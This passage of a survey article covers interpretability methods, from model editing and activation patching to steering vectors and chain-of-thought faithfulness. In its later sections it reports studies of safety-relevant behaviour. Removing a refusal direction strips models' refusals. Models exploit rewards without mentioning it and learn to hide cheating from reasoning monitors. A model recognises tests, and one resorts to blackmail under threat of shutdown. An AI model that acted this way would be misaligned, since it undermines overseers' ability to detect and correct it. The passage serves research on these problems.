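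Here $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves exactly $v_*$. On a standard benchmark, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 99.6%, so a successful edit alone does not show where the model had stored the old fact.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits work best in the layers where causal tracing finds each fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J. They should if an edit works by overwriting the stored fact. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

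One reason is that ROME nearly always works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation between facts to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and the tracing results never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation in editing success.

An edit at one layer may override what other layers have added to the residual stream. If so, tracing shows where a model carries a fact, but researchers need editing to find where a change would be effective. The distinction matters because many researchers had tried to confirm that they had found the right component by editing it and checking that the model's behaviour changed.

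### Who patched first

Patching predates ROME, and Meng and colleagues did not claim to have originated it. They credited Vig and colleagues with showing that causal mediation analysis suits language models. The papers on mediation and interchange interventions both appeared in April 2020, almost two years before ROME. Both cited 2018 work by Giulianelli and colleagues as an earlier intervention, although that work nudged activations along a gradient instead of swapping them.

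ROME's contribution to the method was narrower. Zhang and Nanda credit Meng and colleagues with the version that corrupts the input with random noise, which Meng and colleagues called causal tracing. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, causal tracing and resample ablation as other names for patching. A reader who knows only one of these names could easily miss papers that use the others. Barez and colleagues trace the wider aim of extracting mechanisms back to the 1990s, when researchers converted recurrent networks into finite-state automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states.

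### A circuit of 26 attention heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tried to explain a complete behaviour. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". On sentences like this, it preferred the right name to the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple algorithm for the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

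To find the heads involved, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, which they describe as a generalisation of Vig and colleagues' method. It replaces a head's activation only along chosen routes. A researcher can measure a head's direct contribution to the output, for example, without the effects it has by way of other heads. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups:

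| Group | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record its position |
| Previous-token heads | At the word after the first "John", record that the previous word was "John" |
| Induction heads | Use that record to detect the repeated name by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry this information to the last word and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
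| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and raise her name's score |
| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Take over if the ordinary name movers stop working |

For example, path patching showed that the name movers affected the output directly, and their attention patterns suggested that they copied a name. Wang and colleagues then calculated what each head would add to the output if it attended to only one name. For the name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

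Wang and colleagues cited the attention dispute and the interpretability illusion in BERT as reasons to test their explanation formally. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when they keep the heads in $C$ and replace the activations of all others with averages from similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. They set three tests for a circuit $C$ in a model $M$:

- Faithfulness, in a narrower sense than Jacovi and Goldberg's: the circuit should perform the task about as well as the model. It reached 87% of the model's logit difference.
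- Completeness: removing the same heads $K$ from both should do similar damage, so $|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)|$ should be small for every $K$. It was small for random choices, but a deliberate search found sets with a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference.
- Minimality: every head should matter in some situation. Each one did, though some contributed only about 1%.

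The circuit failed the hardest version of the second test. The first test, which compares the circuit's performance with the model's, was easy to pass. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers matched the model even more closely, but it left out heads that matter when others are removed. When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers from the model, performance fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over.

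Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict errors. If the model rules out whichever name occurs twice, repeating "Mary" should make it answer "John" more often. With "Mary had a good day" inserted before the last sentence, the model gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of these altered prompts without knowing the circuit. They left the feed-forward layers largely unexplained, although the model could not do the task when they removed every feed-forward layer after the first.

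### Saliency mathematics returns

Patching every component separately takes one run per component, which becomes expensive in a large model. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed using gradients to estimate all the effects at once:

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

$M$ is the output measure (such as the logit difference), $a$ is an activation on one input, and $a'$ is the same activation on the other input. One run on each input and one backward pass to compute gradients give estimates for every component.

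This approximation is very close to the old gradient-times-input score. If $a'$ is zero, the right-hand side becomes $-a\cdot\partial M/\partial a$, which is that score with the sign reversed, applied to an activation inside the model instead of a word's vector. Attribution patching in effect uses another sentence as the baseline instead of zero. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) traces the approximation to papers from 2016 and 2017.

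Attribution patching also has the weaknesses of earlier gradient methods. Where the output has levelled off, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' toy function, the gradient is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect. Attention can saturate in the same way. When a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, a tiny change hardly alters that weight, but a complete swap might. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues corrected for attention saturation and recommended using the estimates to decide which components to actually patch. In 2024, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov used Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, which averages gradients along a path between the two inputs.

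Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored each connection between components by the estimated effect of patching it and kept the highest-scoring connections as a circuit. On two of three tasks, this method was better at recovering circuits that people had found by hand than ACDC, a slower automated method that uses real patching. In a small model, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were typically about twice the true size, though they may still have ranked the connections well enough to choose among them. However, the hand-found circuits are a weak standard to judge by, as Wang and colleagues' completeness test shows.

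Other papers have studied the error directly. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds the next term of the series, which measures how the gradient changes along the way from $a$ to $a'$:

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx \delta\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a} + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a$$

$H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) had already split the effect of hiding part of an image into terms of this kind. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error, so measuring a few effects exactly could remove most of it.

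Attribution patching improves on saliency maps mainly because it estimates the result of a specific experiment, and running that experiment once shows whether the estimate was right.

### Attribution graphs

The indirect-object circuit consists of attention heads, so it leaves out most of what feed-forward layers do. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used learned features to include them. Ameisen and colleagues described the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. For a single prompt, it works like this:

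1. A cross-layer transcoder takes the place of the feed-forward layers. Each of its features takes its input from one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and all later ones.
2. The researchers fix the attention weights and scaling factors at the values they had in the original model. They also add error terms to make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong, so the output is the same as before.
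3. With these values fixed, the links between features are linear. The contribution of feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is its strength times a weight, $A_{s\to t} = n_s\, w_{s\to t}$.
4. They drop the weak links, group similar features by hand and draw the rest as a graph.
5. They change features in the original model to test what the graph predicts.

The third step is again gradient times input, but here it is exact because only linear operations remain between the features. The approximation now comes from the transcoder and the fixed attention weights.

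For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from features for Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is good evidence that the model identified the state as an intermediate step. However, Lindsey and colleagues reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successful cases.

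Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* independently tested the method on a known behaviour. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small favours numbers above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already found neurons that, depending on the starting year, together raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, about as accurate as Anthropic's, and built a graph for this one prompt.

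Of the relevant features in the graph, one was most active on the later years in lists of dates, including a year in Roman numerals, and others unexpectedly distinguished odd from even numbers. But the most influential feature for the answer "18" raised the scores of large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could favour 62 even after 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was between 1706 and 1714. The features therefore covered much the same behaviour as the neurons but divided it up differently. Some of the difference may come from choosing features with a single prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues had averaged over many.

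### When several explanations fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests lead to a single explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed the causal abstraction test on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network.

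Jain and Wallace had made a similar objection to attention maps, where "waste" and "was" could both appear to explain a prediction. The objection is more serious here because these explanations have causal support. One reply is that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts what the model will do and shows how to change it. Méloux and colleagues allow for this view, but note that anyone who thinks understanding requires a unique explanation needs stricter criteria. It is uncertain how far the result carries over to language models, where nobody can list all the candidate explanations.

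A further problem with causal abstraction is that its results depend on how researchers match activations to an algorithm's variables. The simplest method swaps a whole activation, but a variable may occupy only part of one. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) therefore lets researchers reversibly translate activations into new coordinates before swapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without limits on this translation, and under fairly mild assumptions, any network can match any algorithm. They perfectly matched language models with random weights to the indirect-object algorithm, even though these models cannot do the task. In such a case the match comes from the translation rather than the model, just as an oversized probe can learn a task by itself.

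Researchers usually allow only linear translations, such as rotations, which assumes that the model stores its variables along straight directions. That assumption may be false, and even a linear search can give exaggerated results. *Whose Effect Is It?* compares swapping whole activations with swapping along a direction trained to have a large effect. If a head gives a token a small weight $\alpha$, the token's score before the softmax has to rise by about $\log(1/\alpha)$ before the weight becomes large. For a weight of 1%, that is a rise of about 4.6. Swapping along a trained direction can raise the score this much when swapping whole activations does not, and so send information along a route the model would not otherwise have used. Whole-activation swaps kept 90% of their effect when the attention weights were frozen, whereas the unwanted effects of trained directions came largely through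 those weights.

### Shared tests

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) observes that most interpretability studies still devise their own evaluations, which makes methods hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, provides common models and tasks, including the indirect-object task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. One track tests methods for finding circuits. It scores how well a circuit performs separately from how closely the circuit matches the full model, because a circuit can outperform the model by leaving out components that work against the right answer. The other track tests methods for finding the variables of a known algorithm in a model's activations.

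In the first results, attribution patching and methods that learn which components to switch off were best at finding circuits. For finding variables, a method that learns directions from examples did best, and SAE features did no better than individual entries of the hidden state. This comparison somewhat favours the method that learns directions, because it trains on the variable it has to find and an SAE does not.

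The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for a shared task. Three teams entered the circuit track and improved on the earlier results, partly by combining several methods. One team entered the other track and also made progress, using translations, some of them non-linear. Sutter and colleagues warned about non-linear translations, so a high score would be more convincing if the same method failed on a model with random weights.

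## From word-vector arithmetic to steering

Steering adds the same vector to a model's activations whatever the input, so it is cruder than activation patching, which copies an activation from one particular input. The vector is meant to represent a concept, such as honesty or French. The idea of adding and subtracting concepts became popular in NLP in 2013, with vectors for single words.

### King − man + woman

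Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released in 2013, trains a small network to predict words from their neighbours and keeps one vector for each word. Many relations between words corresponded to roughly constant offsets between their vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave a point close to the vector for "queen".

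Analogies soon became a standard test of word vectors. To answer "$a$ is to $a^*$ as $b$ is to what?", a program looks for the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the result of the arithmetic:

$$\hat b = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{w \,\notin\, \{a,\, a^*,\, b\}} \cos\big(w,\; b + a^* - a\big)$$

*A Survey of Word Embeddings Evaluation Methods* (2018) lists a Google test set of 19,544 analogy questions and a Microsoft set of 8,000. The Google set has 8,869 questions about meaning and 10,675 about word forms.

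The condition under the "arg max" prevents the program from answering with any of the three words in the question, which can determine whether its answer is correct. In an invented example, the vectors are man (1, 1), woman (1, 1.5), king (4, 1) and queen (4, 3). The arithmetic gives (4, 1.5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with "king" and 0.96 with "queen", so the closest word is "king". With "king" excluded, the program answers "queen" and is scored as correct, although the offset from "man" to "woman" is only a quarter of the distance from "king" to "queen".

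Linzen (2016) pointed out in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* that the offset method can succeed however inconsistent the offsets are, if the right answer is usually the nearest neighbour of $b$, as "screaming" may be for "scream". He proposed comparing the method with baselines that ignore the offset, such as taking the nearest neighbour of $b$.

The rule that an analogy program may not return its input words also distorted a debate about prejudice. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) used analogies to expose gender stereotypes in word vectors. But under this rule, a program cannot complete "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "doctor". In *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019), Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot argued that the usual way of running analogies had exaggerated some biases and perhaps hidden others. They accepted that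 word vectors contain human biases but doubted that analogies were the right tool for measuring them.

Other critics questioned the geometry. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared offsets with people's judgments of how similar two relations are. Offsets matched these judgments much better for some kinds of relation than for others, and Chen and colleagues attributed part of the problem to constraints that any vector space imposes. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall two more objections, that word frequency heavily influenced the vectors and that some of the vectors' interesting properties had little to do with how well a model using them performed.

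### How to make a steering vector

A researcher who wants to make a model more positive collects one set of positive prompts, $P$, and one set of negative prompts, $N$. They run the model on all of them, save the hidden states at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} h(n), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

The second equation describes the intervention. As the model generates text, the researcher adds $v$, scaled by a chosen strength $\alpha$, to the hidden state $h$ at that layer. A negative $\alpha$ moves $h$ in the opposite direction.

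Suppose hidden states had only three entries, with averages of (3, 5, 1) for the positive prompts and (−1, 5, 2) for the negative ones. Subtracting gives $v$ = (4, 0, −1). Steering a hidden state of (0, 2, 1) with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives (2, 2, 0.5). The second entry might record that the text is about films, which is true of both sets, so it cancels. The third might track length. If the positive reviews were shorter, $v$ would reflect length as well as sentiment, and the formula provides no way to separate them.

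If the prompts come in matched pairs, $v$ is the average of the pairs' offsets, which is the word2vec calculation applied to hidden states. An analogy program then looks up the nearest word, while a steered model runs the altered hidden state through its remaining layers and generates text. Steering is therefore a causal experiment, and unlike the analogy test, it doesn't exclude any words as answers.

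### From exact sentences to refusal

In 2022, Subramani, Suresh and Peters used the name "steering vector" for a vector that, when added to GPT-2's hidden states, made it write a chosen sentence almost word for word. They used gradients to search for a separate vector for each sentence. They then used arithmetic on these vectors to change a review's sentiment, shifting its vector by the difference between the average vectors for positive and negative reviews.

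Turner and colleagues dropped the search in 2023. Their method, ActAdd, takes the difference in activations between two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and adds it to the model's activations while the model writes. They stress in their summary, *ActAdd steering language models without optimization*, that this requires no gradient descent and no training data beyond the pair itself. They report broad control over the output with no damage to performance on unrelated tokens. Subramani and colleagues had already steered sentiment, and in 2017 Radford and colleagues had made a network write positive or negative reviews by fixing a single unit. *An introduction to representation engineering* is therefore too generous in crediting Turner and colleagues as the first to steer by concept. Their contribution was to make steering simple enough for anyone to try in an afternoon.

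Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, turned such recipes into a research programme. They thought mechanistic interpretability was too laborious and too focused on neurons and connections to explain complex behaviour, and started instead from patterns across whole populations of neurons, as some neuroscientists do. To find a direction, they put examples into a template such as "The amount of honesty is", recorded the activations, and extracted the main direction along which pairs of examples differed. They used these directions both to detect concepts such as honesty, fairness and power-seeking and to control them. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, they raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points.

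In one of their better-controlled experiments, Zou and colleagues tested whether steering could reduce a model's recitation of memorised text. A Llama 2 model completed 89.3% of a set of famous quotations exactly. Subtracting a direction that separated famous quotations from invented ones cut the figure to 47.6%, and subtracting one derived from the openings of well-known books cut it to 37.9%. When the entries of either vector were shuffled, which keeps its length but changes its direction, the figure stayed above 85%. The model's accuracy at dating historical events fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%, so the intervention had not simply wiped out its knowledge.

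Zou and colleagues' experiment on bias is harder to interpret. When asked to invent patients with the lung disease sarcoidosis, the model described Black women 60% of the time. Subtracting a direction derived from racial stereotypes reduced this to 13%, but it also reduced the share of female patients from 97% to 55%. Zou and colleagues took this as a sign that the model has a unified representation of bias, but it is equally evidence that a vector made for one purpose can change something else.

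Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the difference of means to harmful and harmless instructions. In each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion weights, they found one direction that largely controlled whether the model refused. Removing it by projection, as in amnesic probing, stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, for example, one model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The result made steering look far more precise than it had in earlier work and showed how shallow the models' safety training was.

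### AxBench

Most of these papers chose their own concepts and their own tests. In 2025 Wu and colleagues released AxBench, which put the methods side by side on hundreds of concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. In the steering test, each method had to make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for using the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 2, 1 and 2 points scores 1.5, and one that fails completely on any count scores 0. A separate test measured how well each method could detect the concept in a text. These are the averages:

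| Method | Detection (AUC, 0.5 is guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE features | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Zou and colleagues' method | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

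Asking the model in plain words worked best. Among the methods that only add a vector, the simple difference of means beat SAEs at both tasks, though its steering score was still low. The linear probe in the last row detected concepts about as well as any other method, but its direction was the worst of these for steering. Elazar and colleagues had similarly found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much BERT relied on that property.

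Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebut the verdict on SAEs. AxBench relied on feature labels written by a language model, and a feature with the wrong label will fail even if it is useful. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used labelled examples to choose and name the features, and SAEs then came close to the LoRA score, which suggests that the dictionary did contain useful directions. But SAEs were attractive because they find features without labelled examples, and someone who has such examples can also get a steering direction without an SAE, by subtracting the average activations of one group from those of another.

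Steering can still help where prompting would not, and Nanda gives an example. Anthropic found no misaligned behaviour when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had recognised that it was being tested. Telling a suspicious model that the situation is real is unlikely to help. Anthropic's researchers instead computed the difference between the model's activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user. After they subtracted this difference from the model's activations, it seemed less aware of the test, and they could evaluate it again. Such an experiment needs a control like Zou and colleagues', because a vector that merely disrupts the model might also make it behave worse.

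### Reliability and side effects

Later work suggests that more than one direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones in which any direction can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal, which Arditi and colleagues' prompts had mixed because the harmful instructions were also the ones that got refused. They found one direction for each, at different tokens. Some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, so a monitor could use that representation to flag the request.

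*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that are unsafe, too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and similar kinds had similar directions. But steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off, in which refusing more bad requests meant refusing more good ones. An analysis with SAEs suggests that this is because the directions share a core of refusal features, while the features specific to each kind mainly affect the style of the refusal. This partly supports Arditi and colleagues' claim, since a single direction may control refusal well even if the mechanism has several parts.

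A researcher also cannot reliably tell from a feature's description whether steering with it will work. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel and colleagues describe two features that respond to "green" and raise the scores of green-related words. When they asked the model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature feeds into features for colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer when they asked for the code for green.

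They then had Claude Opus 4.7 guess which feature in each of ten such groups would steer the model. Given only the texts that activated each feature, it scored 0.457 on a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. When it also saw the words each feature promotes and the later features it connects to, it scored 0.355, which is still poor. The notes are preliminary and ten groups is a small sample, but the problem matters in practice. Of several features that seemed to concern desperation, only one made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a fictional shutdown scenario. An auditor who had picked another would have concluded that desperation played no part.

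### Are concepts directions?

All this work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, as do SAEs and linear probes. Under this hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction, or a small set of directions, in its activations. Barez and colleagues list it first among the field's core hypotheses.

The best evidence that models represent concepts as directions is that such simple interventions work. Adding a vector computed by subtracting one average activation from another produces roughly the intended change for refusal, sentiment and truth, often on inputs quite unlike the prompts used to compute it. Shuffled vectors do not have this effect. But successful steering shows only that the later layers respond when activations are shifted along that direction. If a cone of directions has the same effect, the model may not use the one the researcher found.

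The hypothesis also has clear exceptions. In 2024 Engels and colleagues found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. On a circle of seven equally spaced days, the offset from Monday to Tuesday points almost opposite to the one from Thursday to Friday, so no single vector can mean "the next day". An analogy test or a steering vector would have failed here, even though the representation is orderly. Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks can store a sequence by using a different vector size for each position, rather than a different direction. The hypothesis therefore looks like a good approximation for many concepts that are either present or absent, but a poor one for some others.

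Linzen's criticism has had the most influence of the old ones, whether or not researchers learned it from him. Steering results now need to be compared with a random vector and with a prompt, just as analogies needed to be compared with the nearest neighbour. Subtracting hidden states partly solves the frequency problem, because it removes whatever they all share. The problem can return when researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, since directions computed against the same reference prompts will resemble one another for that reason alone. The link between geometry and behaviour is still weak, as the probe's scores on AxBench and the two "green" features show.

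### Belinkov's complaint

When *Representation Engineering* appeared in 2023, Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the BlackboxNLP workshop, welcomed it as important work but wrote that it "fails to engage with a large body of work on these topics". Saphra and Wiegreffe report that he meant both direct precedents and better baselines.

He was right about much of it. The first posted version of the paper cited word2vec, Bolukbasi and colleagues' work on gender, several methods for erasing concepts, and ActAdd. It omitted Subramani and colleagues' steering vectors and the literature on probing classifiers, which Belinkov had surveyed the year before. It also omitted two other obvious precedents, Giulianelli and colleagues' 2018 correction of a network through its probe and the 2019 work by Bau and colleagues, including Belinkov, on controlling individual translation neurons. (The "Bau et al., 2019"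 that the paper does cite is by a different Bau and is about editing photographs.) A revised version cites linear probes, Belinkov's survey and amnesic probing, so Zou and colleagues seem to have repaired part of the omission.

The charge is weaker if it means the paper contained nothing new. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reviewed its contributions in *On Scott Alexander’s description of Representation Engineering*. He considered the detection method familiar, since a plain linear classifier is well known and seemed to work as well. But he credited Zou and colleagues with combining detection and control in one method, so that each could check the other, and thought their way of editing models might need less data than earlier ones. None of the precedents covered nearly as wide a range of concepts on models of that size.

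The missing baselines were probably a bigger problem than the missing citations. On AxBench, a linear probe was far better than Zou and colleagues' method at detecting concepts. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the probe used labels and their method did not, but readers of the probing literature would still have wanted to see it in 2023.

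## Explanations in words

Heat maps, probes and steering vectors leave a researcher with numbers to interpret. A language model can also generate written explanations of its own behavior, which anyone can read. Readable explanations are easy to believe whether or not they are true, so Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction between plausible and faithful explanations matters a great deal here.

### Rationales for a classifier's labels

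*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added written explanations to a dataset of about 570,000 pairs of sentences. People had already judged whether the second sentence of each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and paid annotators then explained these judgments. For "A man plays guitar on stage" and "A man is asleep", an annotator might write "A man cannot play guitar while asleep".

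They then trained recurrent networks to write such free-text rationales, using two designs. In the first, one network chose a label and then wrote a rationale for it. It got 84% of the labels right, but in a sample of correctly labelled pairs, only about 35% of its rationales were correct. In the second, one network wrote a rationale and another chose the label from the rationale alone. Label accuracy fell to 82%, but 64% of the rationales were correct. The second design guarantees that the label depends on the rationale, but it doesn't show how the network that wrote the rationale arrived at it.

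Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2021), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, found that such two-stage systems did poorly on tasks that require reasoning. They then tested whether T5, a transformer that wrote the label and the rationale together, produced both from the same computation. When they added noise to the input, the labels and the rationales got worse at about the same noise level. The words that mattered most for one output also tended to matter for the other. They presented this association as necessary for faithfulness, but it isn't sufficient, because a model could use the same words to choose an answer in one way and justify it in another.

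Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, instead measured whether a rationale helps an observer predict the model's output. They used a second model as the observer and checked this choice with human subjects. The obvious problem is that "The review is clearly negative" gives the output away without explaining it. They therefore separated the rationales from which the observer could predict the output without seeing the input ($k=1$) from the rest ($k=0$), and gave both groups equal weight:

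$$\text{LAS} = \frac12 \sum_{k \in \{0,1\}} \big[\text{Acc}_k(\hat y \mid x, e) - \text{Acc}_k(\hat y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\text{Acc}_k$ is the observer's accuracy at predicting the model's output $\hat y$ in group $k$, given the input $x$ with or without the rationale $e$. Suppose 80% of rationales leak the answer and raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 95%, while the others lower it from 70% to 65%. The plain average is a gain of 19 points, but the adjusted score is 10. One of the tested methods scored about as well as human-written rationales. However, a model that always gave the same false reason for the same kind of decision would also be easy to predict.

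### Chain of thought and undisclosed hints

In 2022, researchers found that large models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps first, and developers later trained "reasoning models" to do this at length. As in Camburu and colleagues' two-stage design, the answer comes after the reasoning and can depend on it. But the model still has access to the question when it writes the answer, so it may not need the reasoning.

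In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added a bias to prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They either made "(A)" the right answer to every worked example or had the user suggest an answer. When the bias pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by up to 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations they read that supported the biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

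The explanations gave reasons other than the bias. One question was whether it is plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without the bias, the model wrote that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football, and answered that the sentence was plausible. With the bias towards "implausible", it wrote that the phrase is not common in football and probably refers to another sport. A reader who saw only the second explanation would think the model lacked knowledge of football.

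In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) repeated the test on models trained to reason. They put hints in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option, and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The researchers also trained models in six settings where an exploit earned reward for wrong answers. The models learned to use the exploit on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

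In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's written reasoning short or inserted a mistake into it, then had the model answer from the altered text. Most answers depended on the reasoning on a set of algebra problems, but fewer than 10% did on some easier tests.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used evidence of this kind to make a general argument. Models may also correct errors silently, such as by writing that 7 × 8 is 54 and then continuing as if it were 56. The paper expects such gaps because a transformer processes information through many heads and neurons in parallel, and a single line of text can include only some of it. About a quarter of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret models.

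### How far the attention dispute repeats itself

The title echoes Jain and Wallace's, and most of the points have counterparts in 2019:

| Point at issue | Attention weights | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Does it include what drove the output? | Weak agreement with gradients and word deletion | Seldom mentions hints that changed the answer |
| Would a different version give the same output? | Often, after shuffling the weights | Often on easy questions, after cutting the text short |
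| Can training make it misleading? | Yes, with a penalty for attending to certain words | Yes, with a penalty for writing about cheating |
| Does the output ever depend on it? | Yes, in diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes | Yes, on problems too long to solve without writing |

The evidence that chain of thought can omit a cause of the model's answer is stronger than the evidence that attention can. Jain and Wallace compared attention with gradients, which are themselves an imperfect measure of influence, while Turpin and colleagues added a biasing hint to the prompt and compared the model's answers with and without it. But the reasons the model gave might also have influenced its answer, so leaving out the hint doesn't make them false.

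Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection that no trained model had produced the adversarial attention weights still partly applies to research on explanations in words. Lanham and colleagues inserted mistakes that a model would not normally write, so its response to them is only indirect evidence about its ordinary reasoning.

The two disputes differ most in what the defenders claim. Wiegreffe and Pinter defended attention as one possible explanation of a prediction, whereas the main defence of chain of thought does not claim that it fully explains the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several companies and institutes, argues that another model can read the text for signs of an intention to misbehave. It accepts that this method, like every other known method of oversight, will miss some misbehaviour. This position is compatible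 with that of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, and Yoshua Bengio signed both papers.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can catch a plan to cheat even if the text omits most of what the model computed. On hard tasks, the model is more likely to write its reasoning down because it needs the text to store intermediate results. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested such a monitor in 2025 on a model that cheated at coding tasks. It caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* also reports that monitoring the reasoning can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone. But when Baker and colleagues penalised the model for reasoning that the monitor flagged, the model learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

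These results justify treating a written plan to cheat as evidence of cheating, but not treating the lack of one as evidence of honesty. Chen, Benton and colleagues doubted that monitoring a model's written reasoning could rule out rare but catastrophic behaviour that doesn't require such reasoning.

### Less reasoning in writing

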